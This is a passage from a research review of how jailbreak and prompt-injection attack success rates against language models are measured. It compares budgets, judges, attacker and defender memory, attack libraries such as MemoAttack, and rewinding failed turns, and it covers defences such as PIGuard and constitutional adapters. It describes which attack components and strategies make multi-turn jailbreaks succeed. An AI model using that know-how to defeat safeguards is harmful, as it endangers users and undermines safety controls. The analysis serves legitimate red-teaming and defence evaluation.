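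Those medians cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded. With GPT-5 Mini behind PIGuard, the search succeeded in 49% of scenarios, and the reported median is 82 queries. If the failures were included, the median would exceed the 800-query limit. A defence that stops more attacks can therefore appear to fail quickly.

More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions as it handled their planted text and then try again. In one challenge, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Yet Nasr and colleagues report that the participants defeated every challenge. The two results are compatible because, at 0.2% per try, about 350 independent tries give an even chance of at least one success.

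The success rate per submission is hard to interpret. The organisers rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had already won had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and beginners' attempts were counted in the same total. This may be why some defences appeared to make attacks more successful. With a defence that marks off parts of the input, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it.

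The overall win rates can also overstate how far people outperformed the search. On the 29 scenarios both attempted, people won 100% and the search won 69%, but a scenario counted as a human win if any participant succeeded, while the search had a single run. Three participants each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them won 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### What an unlimited budget can show

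Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how hard it is to break. This follows a convention in computer security, where testers assume a capable attacker who knows the system's design. A defence can still count as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone could obtain, but not if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day.

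A large attack budget seems the right choice for checking a developer's claim of near-zero risk, because anyone can produce a low success rate by stopping the attacker early. It is also realistic when the attacker can rehearse on a copy of the system and needs to succeed only once, like the supplier with the doctored invoice.

However, the resulting rate doesn't measure the chance that a particular deployment will be breached. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try, which a real attacker normally wouldn't see. A test that ignores the effort an attack takes also doesn't measure how much a defence slows the attacker down, and delay is valuable wherever a provider bans users.

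In scenarios where the search succeeded, PIGuard raised the median number of queries needed against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. If every failure carried a 10% risk of a ban, an attacker would avoid a ban through 12 failures 28% of the time, but through 45 failures less than 1% of the time. Few operators would want PIGuard, since it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. But the example shows how a defence could fail the unlimited test and still prevent most attacks on a real service. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

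### Which part of an attack earns the gain

Budgets and judges distort comparisons between attacks as well as between defences. Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests. Each attack first used its own judge and its original settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions. The researchers then capped every attack at ten interactions with no restarts, and separately required three judges to agree on each success. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

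| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten interactions, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

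Crescendo rises from last under the original conditions to second under the common conditions. Foot-in-the-Door falls from second to last, almost entirely because of the judge. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lose more from the smaller budget, since both can normally switch to a new plan when one fails.

The strict recount may slightly understate the success of Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack. An attack that uses a lenient judge while it runs may stop as soon as that judge scores a success, even if another turn would have produced a more harmful response. Rerunning each attack with the strict judges used during the run would settle this. Even so, the original figures clearly don't show which attack is strongest.

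Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with their counterparts from other attacks. The component that writes the messages made the largest difference. Rewriting refused messages and deciding when to retry or restart brought moderate gains. The two best message writers, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, compose each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. The researchers suggest that this may explain the advantage. If so, multiple turns help partly because the attacker can learn from each reply. But the message writers also differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't vary this feature alone.

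Repetition was surprisingly good at producing variety. X-Teaming prepares a set of distinct strategies before it starts, while Crescendo's writer has only one, but when the researchers increased the writer's randomness and ran it several times, it eventually did about as well. An attack with an elaborate planner should therefore have to beat a simpler attack that gets the same number of restarts. An attack that combined Crescendo's writer with X-Teaming's other components did better than both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models.

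### Defences that hold against many tries but not in conversation

The most useful comparison of tries, learning and turns is in *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), which tests several defences on the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with the same judge. One defence is a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Another, refusal steering, adds a fixed pattern associated with refusing to the model's internal activations.

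Their own method uses an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model. They trained one adapter on synthetic documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values Claude should have. They trained another on similar documents without the values and subtracted it from the first. The training data contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

The table converts their results into attack success rates. The figures for the adapter are averages over three training runs.

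| Defence | 75 independent tries | PAIR, 15 queries | Crescendo, up to 20 queries | ActorAttack, typically 21–27 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 44% | 99% | 95% |
| Safety system prompt | 16% | 26% | 96% | 90% |
| Refusal steering | 24% | 4% | 91% | 88% |
| Constitutional adapter | 13% | 3% | 75% | 59% |

The system prompt looks like a strong defence in the first column, where each try is a random variation on the request, but it is nearly useless against a conversation that uses about a quarter as many queries. The number of tries evidently can't explain the difference.

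PAIR and Crescendo are more closely matched, since both used the same attacker model and both adapt to the target's replies, but PAIR's target does not have the earlier exchanges in its context. With refusal steering in place, PAIR succeeded on 4% of the goals and Crescendo on 91%. This is stronger evidence than MultiBreak's that a continuing conversation itself helps the attack.

The comparison between PAIR and Crescendo isn't conclusive, because the two attackers didn't have equal chances to learn. PAIR split its 15 queries into five streams of three, while Crescendo could adapt over ten turns and back up as many as ten times when the target refused. A cleaner test would give both attackers equally long chains of attempts and change only what the target sees.

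Length by itself might also weaken a defence. To test this, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a fixed attack. The more text they inserted, the less the system prompt helped, until the model did worse than it would have with no system prompt. Refusal steering and the adapters remained effective. A long conversation also pushes the system prompt further back, which may partly explain why the system prompt failed against Crescendo. But refusal steering remained effective with the added text and still failed in conversation, so length can't fully explain why defences fail there.

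The adapters were the best defense against conversational attacks, but those attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The adapters also made the model refuse more harmless requests and write worse code. Their benefits were somewhat smaller and less consistent in the three other model families. All the models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, so a large commercial model might behave differently. The need to test with more than one kind of attack depends less on the model. A developer who had run only the 75-try attack would have shipped the system prompt with some confidence.

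### Why the rates don't form a ranking

Each study calculates its success rate over something different. Ha and colleagues started with conversations that had already worked on some model, and Song and colleagues started with scripts selected for their success. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, a scenario counted as lost if any one of hundreds of people broke it. Owiredu-Ashley counted single conversations. Even a shared scoring scale doesn't make results comparable. Ha and colleagues used the StrongREJECT scale, as did Lowet and Kurzeja, but a score of 0.4 counts as a success in one study and a failure in the other.

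A higher rate in one row of the table below therefore doesn't mean that the attack was stronger or the model weaker than in another row. Differences within a study are more informative, provided the researchers changed only one thing at a time. For a real service, the most relevant figure is in the row with the closest memory rules and budget, if the judge's definition of success matches the harm in question.

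| Study and attack | What the attacker kept | What the defender kept | Budget | Judge | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, replaying the 2024 human conversations | Nothing new; the messages reflect what people had learned earlier | The conversation, or nothing before the single prompt | One run per format; best of three formats also reported | GPT-4o, score of at least 0.25 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B |
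| Song and colleagues, fixed scripts | Nothing | The conversation, within one try | 1, 5 or 10 tries | Llama Guard and GPT-4o mini, reported separately | Five models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Owiredu-Ashley, live conversation | The whole dialogue, without scores | The whole dialogue | One conversation of up to 10 rounds per pairing | Three models, at least two agreeing | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
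| Nasr and colleagues, search | Selected attempts, scores and feedback | Nothing between queries | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Automatic check of the agent's actions, with manual verification | Four models, with and without added defences |
| Nasr and colleagues, human contest | Whatever each person had seen | Nothing between submissions | Over 500 people in all | Automatic check, with human judges for appeals | Ten models and five defences |
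| Zhang and colleagues, five attacks | The dialogue and the judge's feedback, used differently by each attack | The conversation, except turns the attacker rolled back | 10 or up to 50 interactions | Each attack's own judge, or three in agreement | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 8B and 70B |
| Lowet and Kurzeja, repeated tries | Nothing | Nothing | 75 tries | Claude Haiku 4.5, score above 0.5 | Mainly Qwen3.5-4B |
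| Lowet and Kurzeja, PAIR | Up to two earlier tries per stream | Nothing | 15 queries | The same | The same |
| Lowet and Kurzeja, Crescendo | The conversation | The conversation, except exchanges the attacker backed out of | Up to 20 queries | The same | The same |

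## Measuring what the attacker gains from its own history

A tester can measure how much an attacker gains from remembering its failures by giving two versions of the attacker the same number of tries and letting only one see what happened earlier. Few published success rates come with such a comparison. Jain and colleagues included one in their July 2026 benchmark, and they also reported how many battles the attackers had won by the end of each round. Readers can therefore estimate the gain roughly from the round-by-round wins and more directly from the comparison.

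### How the benchmark works

Each of the 21 scenarios gives the defending model a job and the attacker control of some text the defender will read. Eleven scenarios are indirect injections, six concern leaks of private data, two concern unsafe output, one concerns an unapproved software package, and one concerns the defender's hidden instructions. In one scenario, the attacker writes a supplier's answer to a security questionnaire and wins if the defender gives that supplier a score of at least 70. In another, the defender drafts replies to support tickets, and the attacker wins if a forbidden referral code appears in any reply, including the reply to the attacker's own ticket.

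Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each played both attacker and defender in the 945 battles, with five battles for every combination of attacker, defender and scenario. The attacker saw its earlier texts, the defender's replies and feedback from the success check. The defenders had no tools, so a program checked what they wrote rather than any real-world effect.

These automatic checks are repeatable but crude. A broader check that searches the defender's whole output for protected text finds 152 wins instead of 108. Of the 44 extra wins, 40 come from two scenarios, and in some the defender only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. Jain and colleagues' abstract on the ICML website gives 15-round success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% across the three defenders, while the full paper gives 7.9% to 16.8%. These differences matter when ranking the models. The figures below use the full paper's main check.

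The choice of tasks also affects the curve. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. That makes sense in a study of adaptation, but it favours tasks on which the success rate starts low and rises. A random sample of office tasks might produce a flatter curve.

### What repetition alone would produce

The table compares the attackers' wins with a resampling baseline, which is the number of wins expected if every round had the same chance of success as the first.

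| Rounds allowed | Battles won, of 945 | Success rate | Wins expected from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% | 9 |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% | 15 |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% | 30 |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% | 44 |

The curve was still rising when the battles stopped after 15 rounds. Jain and colleagues chose that cutoff to reduce computing costs, so 11.4% is not an upper limit. Of the 23 wins in the last five rounds, 12 were against Gemini, 9 against GPT-5.4 and only 2 against Opus.

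With p = 3/945, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^15 gives a baseline of 4.7%, less than half the observed 11.4%. But this baseline comes from only three wins, so the 95% confidence interval for the first-round rate is wide, from about 0.1% to 0.9%. Over 15 tries, that becomes 1.6% to 13%. The observed rate lies inside that range, so the totals alone can't rule out simple repetition.

The formula also overstates the baseline when tasks differ in difficulty, as it did for MultiBreak's scripts, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that it may not fit adaptive attacks either. Difficulty clearly varied here, since the support-ticket scenario accounted for 30 of the 108 wins and six scenarios had none. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this variation by assuming that each task's chance of success per try follows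 a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The share of tasks still unbroken after N tries is then the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to N − 1. If the average chance stays at 0.32% and α is set, for illustration, to 0.05, most tasks are nearly unbreakable, a few are much easier, and the 15-try baseline falls from 4.7% to 3.4%.

The timing of the wins is more informative than the total. Under pure repetition, the first round should produce at least as many wins as the second or the third, however much the tasks differ in difficulty, because battles already won drop out. At least a third of the 35 wins in the first three rounds, or about 12, should therefore have come in round one. Only 3 did, and the probability of 3 or fewer under pure repetition is about 1 in 1,500.

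Later attempts were therefore better than first attempts, but the curve doesn't show why. The attackers may have learned from the replies, or they may have opened with a cautious probe because they expected more rounds. An attacker with only one try might have made a stronger first attempt, so the early wins in a 15-round battle don't show how well an attacker would do in a shorter one.

### Taking the history away

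The control partly removes this ambiguity. Attackers won 13 of 36 battles with their history and none of 36 without it. Opus and GPT-5.4 each played both roles on three scenarios, with three battles per combination in each condition.

The zero is informative even with only 36 battles. At 95% confidence, the true success rate without history could be as high as 9.6%, or about 0.7% per try. Even at that limit, repetition would account for only about a quarter of the attackers' 36% success rate with history.

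However, Opus accounted for 11 of the 13 wins, in 18 battles with history. GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18, which is compatible with no benefit. The control had only three battles per combination, too few to show which tasks learning helps with most. In two of the wins, the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which is arguably harmless. Without those two wins, the total is 11 of 36, still far above zero.

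The size of the gap also does not carry over to the other scenarios. In the main experiment, attackers won 26% of battles on these three scenarios, more than twice the overall rate, and an attacker's history cannot help it on tasks that no attacker can break.

Another difficulty is that the attacker without history lost its own earlier texts, the defender's replies and the feedback from the success check all at once. A real attacker may have some of these and not others. A supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice, for example, remembers what the invoice said but never sees the agent's reply. A more useful control would remove one kind of information at a time.

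An attacker that can't see its earlier texts may also write nearly the same one fifteen times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that repeated tries are informative only if they really differ. In one of its comparisons, each request had a single fixed wording and the target ran with its randomness switched off, so a hundred tries barely differed. It recommends reporting the median number of distinct replies divided by the number of tries. Testers could apply the same measure to the attacker's texts. They could also give the attacker without history a list of different approaches in advance, to separate the effect of variety from that of learning.

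*CoER* (2026) comes closer to the control that removes one thing at a time. It tested a trained attacker against Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with at most three injections per task and 1,187 results in each condition. The attacker succeeded 38.8% of the time with its full history and 29.6% with no history or feedback. Hiding only its earlier attempts lowered the success rate by 3.0 percentage points, and hiding only the defender's updated behaviour lowered it by 1.9.

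The most puzzling result came from replacing the attacker's history with history from other tasks. The attacker lost only 2.8 points, compared with 9.2 when its history was empty, so it kept about two-thirds of the benefit. General lessons about the defender may explain this. But an attacker trained with history in its input may also write worse when that history is missing, so some of the 9.2-point drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather than from lost knowledge.

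Other studies find effects of very different sizes. *SIR* (2026), which attacks agents that operate a computer, gave its attacker ten rounds both with and without strategies extracted from failed runs. Adding the strategies raised the success rate against Gemini 3.5 Flash from 8% to 28%, the largest gain among its targets. In *PLAGUE*, Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar (2026) found that giving the existing attack GOAT its attack history made a negligible difference, so they switched the history off to save money. They allowed only six calls to the target, which left little history to learn from.

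They then added feedback on why the attacker's last message had failed. This raised the success rate from 47.0% to 59.0% on OpenAI's o3, but only from 24.8% to 25.7% on Claude Opus 4.1. The gain evidently depends on the target model, so a tester can't safely reuse a figure from another study.

### The repeated-sampling objection

Yang and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that repeated sampling may largely explain the success of multi-turn jailbreaks, as Novikova and colleagues report in *Reject, Remember, Retry*. An attacker that backtracks after every refusal gets another sample from the model each time, so a study that compares it with a single prompt may credit conversational skill for success that came from the extra samples. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of unequal comparison to judging a treatment by comparing two-year survival with it to three-year survival without it.

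Novikova and colleagues answer that their attack had the same query budget per run as its rivals, and that it beat them on part of the test with a fifth of the budget. Against GPT-4o, one run of at most 20 queries succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench requests, while the best rival reached 15.6% over five runs. They write in their discussion that one run of their attack beat five runs of every rival on four of the six target models, but their results table shows this for only three.

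This answer shows that Novikova and colleagues' attack beats other conversational attacks, but those also adapt to the target's replies. It doesn't show that any of these attacks beats repeating a single prompt. The team leaves that comparison to future work. They also accept that about half their queries are retries and consider this an accurate description of how the attack works. Their best evidence is that versions of the attack with the same retry budget did much better when the attacker remembered its rejected attempts.

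Jain and colleagues ran a similar control, and its results support the same answer. On those three tasks, all fifteen tries without memory failed, so repetition can't explain most of what the Opus attacker achieved. But repetition may well explain an attacker's gains where single tries often succeed. In Song and colleagues' test, for example, resending fixed RedQueen scripts raised their success rate from 38% to 89% within ten tries, which left little room for learning to improve it. Memory probably matters most on tasks where a first attempt almost never works.

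The same objection applies to another result from Jain and colleagues. Against each defender, the three attackers' pooled results contained 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct winning inputs as the best attacker's alone, but they came from three times as many battles. No two winning inputs were identical, so running the best attacker three times as long would probably have produced about three times as many.

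Pooling may have a different advantage, because attackers can differ in which weaknesses they find. In one scenario, the attacker tries to get free goods from a game merchant. Against a GPT-5.4 merchant, GPT-5.4 won 3 of 5 battles as the attacker, although it was the weakest attacker overall. Opus, the strongest, won none of 5, and none of 15 in the baseline condition of a follow-up experiment. But small samples can exaggerate such differences. Against a Gemini merchant, Opus also lost all 5 battles in the main experiment but won 10 of 15 in the follow-up's baseline condition.

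### What a saved attack loses

The frozen replay is another check on the role of luck. Jain and colleagues sent the inputs from 62 winning battles to the model that had originally lost, and 67% of trials succeeded.

If the attackers had won only because a defender happened to reply badly to an ordinary input, the replays would rarely have worked. Attackers won 108 of the 13,189 rounds in the main experiment, or 0.8%. The replays used about seven inputs each on average, so at that rate only about 6% of them would have succeeded. The attackers had therefore found unusually effective inputs. The replay doesn't show whether they found them by learning or by trying many different things, so the history control is still necessary.

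Replays of the saved attacks failed a third of the time on the original target, although every attack had succeeded before. Models sample their replies, so an input that works once may fail the next time. Replays succeeded 74% of the time on Gemini, 69% on GPT-5.4 and 44% on Opus. On models other than the original target, they succeeded only 12% of the time.

A shared collection of saved attacks is a poor way to rank models, because it contains attacks fitted to the models that helped supply it. Such a model looks weaker than an equally vulnerable model that did not contribute. The full set succeeded in 10.8% of trials on Opus, 19.4% on GPT-5.4 and 60.8% on Gemini. Excluding the attacks originally found on the model being tested lowered these rates to 2.7%, 7.3% and 40.3%.

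Saved attacks can also make a single model seem safer than it is. Live attackers starting with no notes won 7.9% of their battles against Opus, while saved attacks that had worked against the other two models succeeded in only 2.7% of trials. The mix of scenarios differed, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but a developer who tested Opus only with attacks found on other models would have missed most of what a live attacker can do. Saved attacks are more useful for checking whether a known weakness has been fixed, provided the tester runs each one several times.

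### Attackers that carry lessons between tasks

The attackers in these battles kept their history only until each battle ended. Real attackers remember useful tricks when they move on to another target or request, and some automated attacks now keep a permanent library of lessons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, introduce MemoAttack, which stores general tactics, each with a record of how often it has led to progress or success. When choosing a tactic, it favours those with good records but sometimes tries one whose value is still uncertain. It adds new tactics on a trial basis, retires those that stop working and occasionally retries a retired one.

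MemoAttack was tested on 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection against each of three models, with up to 80 attempts per request. It succeeded on 147 of 150, or 98%, while the best rival succeeded on 122. In successful runs it needed 7.39 attempts on average, 45.9% fewer than that rival's 13.66. Counting only successful runs probably doesn't explain the lower average, since MemoAttack succeeded on more requests, presumably including harder ones.

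Removing the library gives a better estimate of what the stored lessons add. On 72 requests to Kimi K2.5, the full system succeeded on 71 and the version without the library on 59. Both versions could still learn from failures within a request, so the difference measures only the effect of carrying lessons from one request to the next. A version that kept the library but picked tactics at random succeeded on only 61, which suggests that stored lessons help little unless the attacker can tell which one applies.

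The reported number of attempts leaves out those used to build the library. MemoAttack first searched until it had succeeded on 50 other requests. If each success took 13.3 attempts, the average for the version without a library, this warm-up took at least 665 attempts. The library then saved about 5.6 attempts per success, so it would take roughly 120 further successes to save as many attempts as the warm-up used. Someone who wants only one forbidden answer would gain nothing by building a library, but could benefit immediately from using someone else's.

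PLAGUE, an attack by Bhuiya and colleagues, has a simpler library. It stores the plan and the questions from each successful attack and retrieves up to two plans that worked for similar goals. On 200 HarmBench requests, adding this step raised the success rate from 58.2% to 66.2% on o3, but only from 31.0% to 31.8% on Claude Opus 4.1. The 81.4% for o3 in the paper's abstract is an average harmfulness score, so it isn't comparable with these success rates, which are shares of requests.

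### When battles are no longer independent

The usual confidence interval for a success rate assumes that the result of one battle doesn't affect the next. An attacker with a permanent library breaks that assumption. Suppose it attacks the shop's support bot 100 times, discovers in the seventh battle that the bot accepts a certain kind of false claim, and wins 90 battles. The standard 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. But if the attacker started again with an empty library, it might not make the discovery until the sixtieth battle, or at all, so the 100 battles are closer to one observation of how the attacker learns than to 100 separate observations of the bot.

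If m battles share a library and the correlation between any two results is ρ, a standard formula gives the variance of the success rate as 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent battles. With 50 battles and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the 50 battles provide about as much information as 8 or 9 independent ones. Real correlations will vary with how far apart the battles are, but adding more tasks to the same run can't remove the problem.

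One solution is to stop the attacker's learning before the test begins. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) freezes the set of attack ideas its attacker has discovered, then allows one attack on each new instance. This measures how well the ideas carry over without further search. The result still depends on which ideas that attacker happened to discover, so a tester should build several sets from scratch and compare them.

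To measure how quickly the attacker improves, the tester has to let it keep learning during the test. The tester can then repeat the whole sequence of tasks, starting from an empty library and using a different order each time. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) summarises its learning attackers over several fixed orders for this reason. Each complete sequence counts as one observation, and the tester should report success rates separately for early and late tasks, because the attacker has more experience when it reaches the late ones.

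A library can also spread a judge's mistakes. In MemoAttack, the same model scores the attempts during the search and decides whether the attack has succeeded. If it mistakes a harmless reply for a successful attack, the attacker records the tactic as a success and becomes more likely to use it again. One error can lead to a series of false successes. A second judge that gives the attacker no feedback would have a better chance of catching them.

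## Measuring the effect of the defender's memory

A tester can also hold the attacker's memory fixed and change what the defender remembers. Jain and colleagues did this in one experiment and Novikova and colleagues in another. In both, the attacker did best when it remembered failures that the defender no longer remembered. The effect varied a great deal with the task, though, and was reversed in one comparison.

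### Defender memory and attacker instructions

Jain and colleagues ran 216 battles in three of their scenarios, with Opus attacking Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. In the meeting scenario, the defender extracts action items from a transcript and loses if a certain account number appears in them. In the password scenario, the defender is a coding assistant whose input contains a secret from another user's session. In the paper scenario, the defender reviews conference submissions, and the attacker, writing as an author, tries to get a paper accepted despite its low scores.

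Half of the battles used a fresh-session defender, which starts every round without the earlier dialogue, and half used a persistent-session defender, which keeps it. The attacker's instructions also came in two versions, one for each kind of defender. Jain and colleagues tried every combination, so in half of the battles the instructions described the wrong kind of defender.

| Attacker's instructions | Defender | Instructions correct? | Meeting | Password | Paper | All battles won |
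|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For new sessions | Fresh | Yes | 13/18 | 13/18 | 5/18 | 31/54 (57.4%) |
| For new sessions | Persistent | No | 1/18 | 11/18 | 5/18 | 17/54 (31.5%) |
| For a lasting dialogue | Fresh | No | 0/18 | 2/18 | 0/18 | 2/54 (3.7%) |
| For a lasting dialogue | Persistent | Yes | 0/18 | 4/18 | 4/18 | 8/54 (14.8%) |

The paper's main result comes from the top two rows, where memory lowers the attacker's success rate by 25.9 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.01. Treating the battles as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 44 points for the drop.

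The attacker won 14 fewer battles against the persistent defender than against the fresh one, and the meeting scenario accounts for 12 of the 14. In the other two scenarios combined, the attacker won 18 of 36 battles against the fresh defender and 16 of 36 against the persistent one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.8). The overall 26-point drop in the attacker's success rate is therefore not representative of those two scenarios.

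The tasks may explain the difference. A defender that has already read several versions of the same meeting has good reason to distrust the latest one. In the password scenario, some failures look more like slips. In one published transcript, Opus says it can't share another user's credentials, then prints the password in the same reply while explaining how to encode it. Opus was already refusing, so a record of earlier refusals might not have helped.

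The fresh-session figure of 57.4% may also be too high. In a larger July study, Jain and colleagues ran 540 fresh-session battles with the same attacker, defenders and scenarios, and the attacker won 41%. Against that baseline, the attacker's 31.5% win rate against the persistent defender is a drop of about 10 points. This is only a rough check, because the two experiments may have differed in timing or in the attacker's exact prompt. The meeting result still clearly holds, since the attacker won 61% of the meeting battles in the larger study and only 1 of 18 against the persistent defender. But the password result does not hold, because the attacker won only 36% of the password battles in the larger study, well below the 61% it won against the persistent defender in the smaller experiment.

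With the instructions for a lasting dialogue, the direction reverses, and the attacker wins 2 battles against the fresh defender and 8 against the persistent one. This reversal could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues don't report a test of the difference, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09. The stratified test they used for the headline pair, which compares battles within each scenario and defender, gives p = 0.07. Four of the six extra wins come from Gemini on the paper scenario, where the attacker went from winning 0 of 6 battles to winning 4 of 6.

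The fresh defender's 3.7% could also be a result of the false instructions. An attacker that expects the defender to remember may build on earlier rounds, and its messages would then make little sense to a defender that never received those rounds. In that case, the 3.7% measures how badly a misinformed attacker does and is weak evidence about whether forgetting protects a model.

False instructions can't explain the headline fall as easily. The attacker in the second row was also misinformed, but it did worse when its instructions were corrected, winning 8 battles instead of 17. The instructions for a lasting dialogue may have been poor. Across the whole experiment, attackers won 48 of 108 battles with the new-session instructions and 10 of 108 with the lasting-dialogue instructions, a much larger difference than the defender's memory made.

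The effect of the defender's memory depended on the attacker's instructions. Memory lowered the success rate by 25.9 points with one set of instructions and raised it by 11.1 points with the other. The difference between these effects is 37 points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 58 points. Comparing the two correctly informed attackers gives a fall of 42.6 points, but Jain and colleagues point out that this comparison changes the instructions as well as the defender's memory.

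In a real deployment, a persistent attacker can try several approaches and keep whichever works, so the most useful comparison is probably between the best attacks on each kind of defender. Choosing the better of these two sets of instructions for each defender gives the headline figures of 57.4% and 31.5%. A better attack on the persistent defender than either of these could narrow the gap.

### Erasing failed turns in R³

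Novikova and colleagues studied an attacker that controls the target's memory. Their attack, R³ (Reject, Remember, Retry), uses one model to write messages and another to judge the target's replies. The judge scores each reply for risk from 0 to 100, decides whether the attack has succeeded and explains its decision. If the score doesn't beat the highest so far, the program deletes the exchange from the conversation the target receives. A third model keeps a short summary, including what failed and why, which the attacker uses to write its next message.

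This is a form of rewinding, but the rule deletes friendly replies that make no progress as well as refusals. The limit of 20 queries per run allows ten turns and ten retries.

Novikova and colleagues removed the attack's components one at a time to find out which part mattered. The table arranges their results by what each side kept.

| | Target loses failed turns | Target keeps failed turns |
|---|---|---|
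| **Attacker remembers failed turns** | 51.1% with the summary; 48.3% with the judge's explanations | 35.6% |
| **Attacker forgets failed turns** | 36.1% | Not run |

A task counts as a success here if any of five runs succeeded, so the attacker could send up to 100 queries per task across those runs. Each figure is the average of two success rates, one for 15 tasks from the Crescendo paper against Llama 3 8B and one for 90 HarmBench tasks against GPT-4o.

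The top row, where the attacker kept its summary, best isolates the effect of the target's memory. Leaving the failed turns in the conversation lowered the attacker's success rate by 15.5 points. The left-hand column, where the failed turns were removed from the target's input, shows how much the attacker's memory helped. Giving the attacker the judge's explanations raised its success rate from 36.1% to 48.3%, and giving it the summary raised the rate slightly more. Attackers that forgot their failures also used the most tokens per task, perhaps because they kept writing similar messages.

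Novikova and colleagues conclude that deleting failed turns doesn't help unless the attacker remembers them, because success rates of 36.1% and 35.6% are almost the same. But the two versions of the attack behind those figures differ in the attacker's memory as well as the target's. To measure whether deletion helps an attacker that forgets failed turns, one would also need to test that attacker against a target that keeps everything. Deletion alone would add 16 points if the attacker succeeded on only 20% of tasks in that test, but nothing if it succeeded on 36%.

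The figures are also less precise than they look. The 15 Crescendo tasks count for as much as the 90 HarmBench tasks, so a single Crescendo task moves the average by 3.3 points, more than the difference between the two kinds of notes. The difference between 36.1% and 35.6% equals one HarmBench task. The 15.5-point effect of the target's memory could come from as few as 8 of the 105 tasks or as many as 28, if neither benchmark moved in the opposite direction.

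Both targets date from 2024, and Novikova and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the newest models. A single judge model, CompassJudge-32B, guided every attack and determined whether it succeeded. In one published example, it classified an attack as successful even though it gave the reply a risk score of only 35.

### Choosing what to erase

The target in R³ keeps some of its failed turns, because once the attacker has used its ten retries, the program keeps every later exchange, whatever the score. In the main experiments, between 68% and 94% of the multi-turn runs used up their retries, depending on the target. A target that lost every failed turn might do worse than the left-hand column suggests.

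The rule can also waste the attacker's remaining retries, because almost no later reply can beat an early one that scores above 80 without counting as a success. Runs that reached this range later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs whose best score was between 40 and 60. Novikova and colleagues suggest deleting a turn only when the score falls back to the bottom of the scale, but they haven't tested this.

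Other attacks handle failure differently. According to Novikova and colleagues, Crescendo removes refused exchanges from the conversation shown to both its attacker and the target, so neither has a record of them. GOAT, ActorAttack and X-Teaming leave refusals in place. Zhang and colleagues treat the rule for retrying, going back or starting again as a separate component. The five attacks they tested base this rule variously on refusals, harmfulness scores or similarity to the goal. A success rate against a "persistent" target can therefore depend on how the attacker's program handles failure.

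Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested rewinding on more recent models in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They ran two attacks for five turns on 159 HarmBench tasks, then gave the failed attempts five more turns. Some continued from the whole failed conversation. Others went back to the highest-scoring turn and kept everything before it. A third group went back to the same turn but kept only the shortest run of recent messages that could reach that score again in a new conversation.

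| Attack and target | After five turns | Whole conversation kept | Back to best turn | Back to best turn, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 25.1% | 33.9% |
| X-Teaming, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| ActorBreaker, GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 24.6% |
| ActorBreaker, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.4% | 46.5% | 45.9% | 50.3% |

Rewinding the conversation added little by itself. Averaged over six targets, it gained 1.7 points more than continuing for X-Teaming and nothing more for ActorBreaker. Shortening the history as well added another 6.9 points for X-Teaming and 5.0 for ActorBreaker. R³ may have gained more from rewinding because it can rewind after every failure, while these attacks rewound only once, after five turns.

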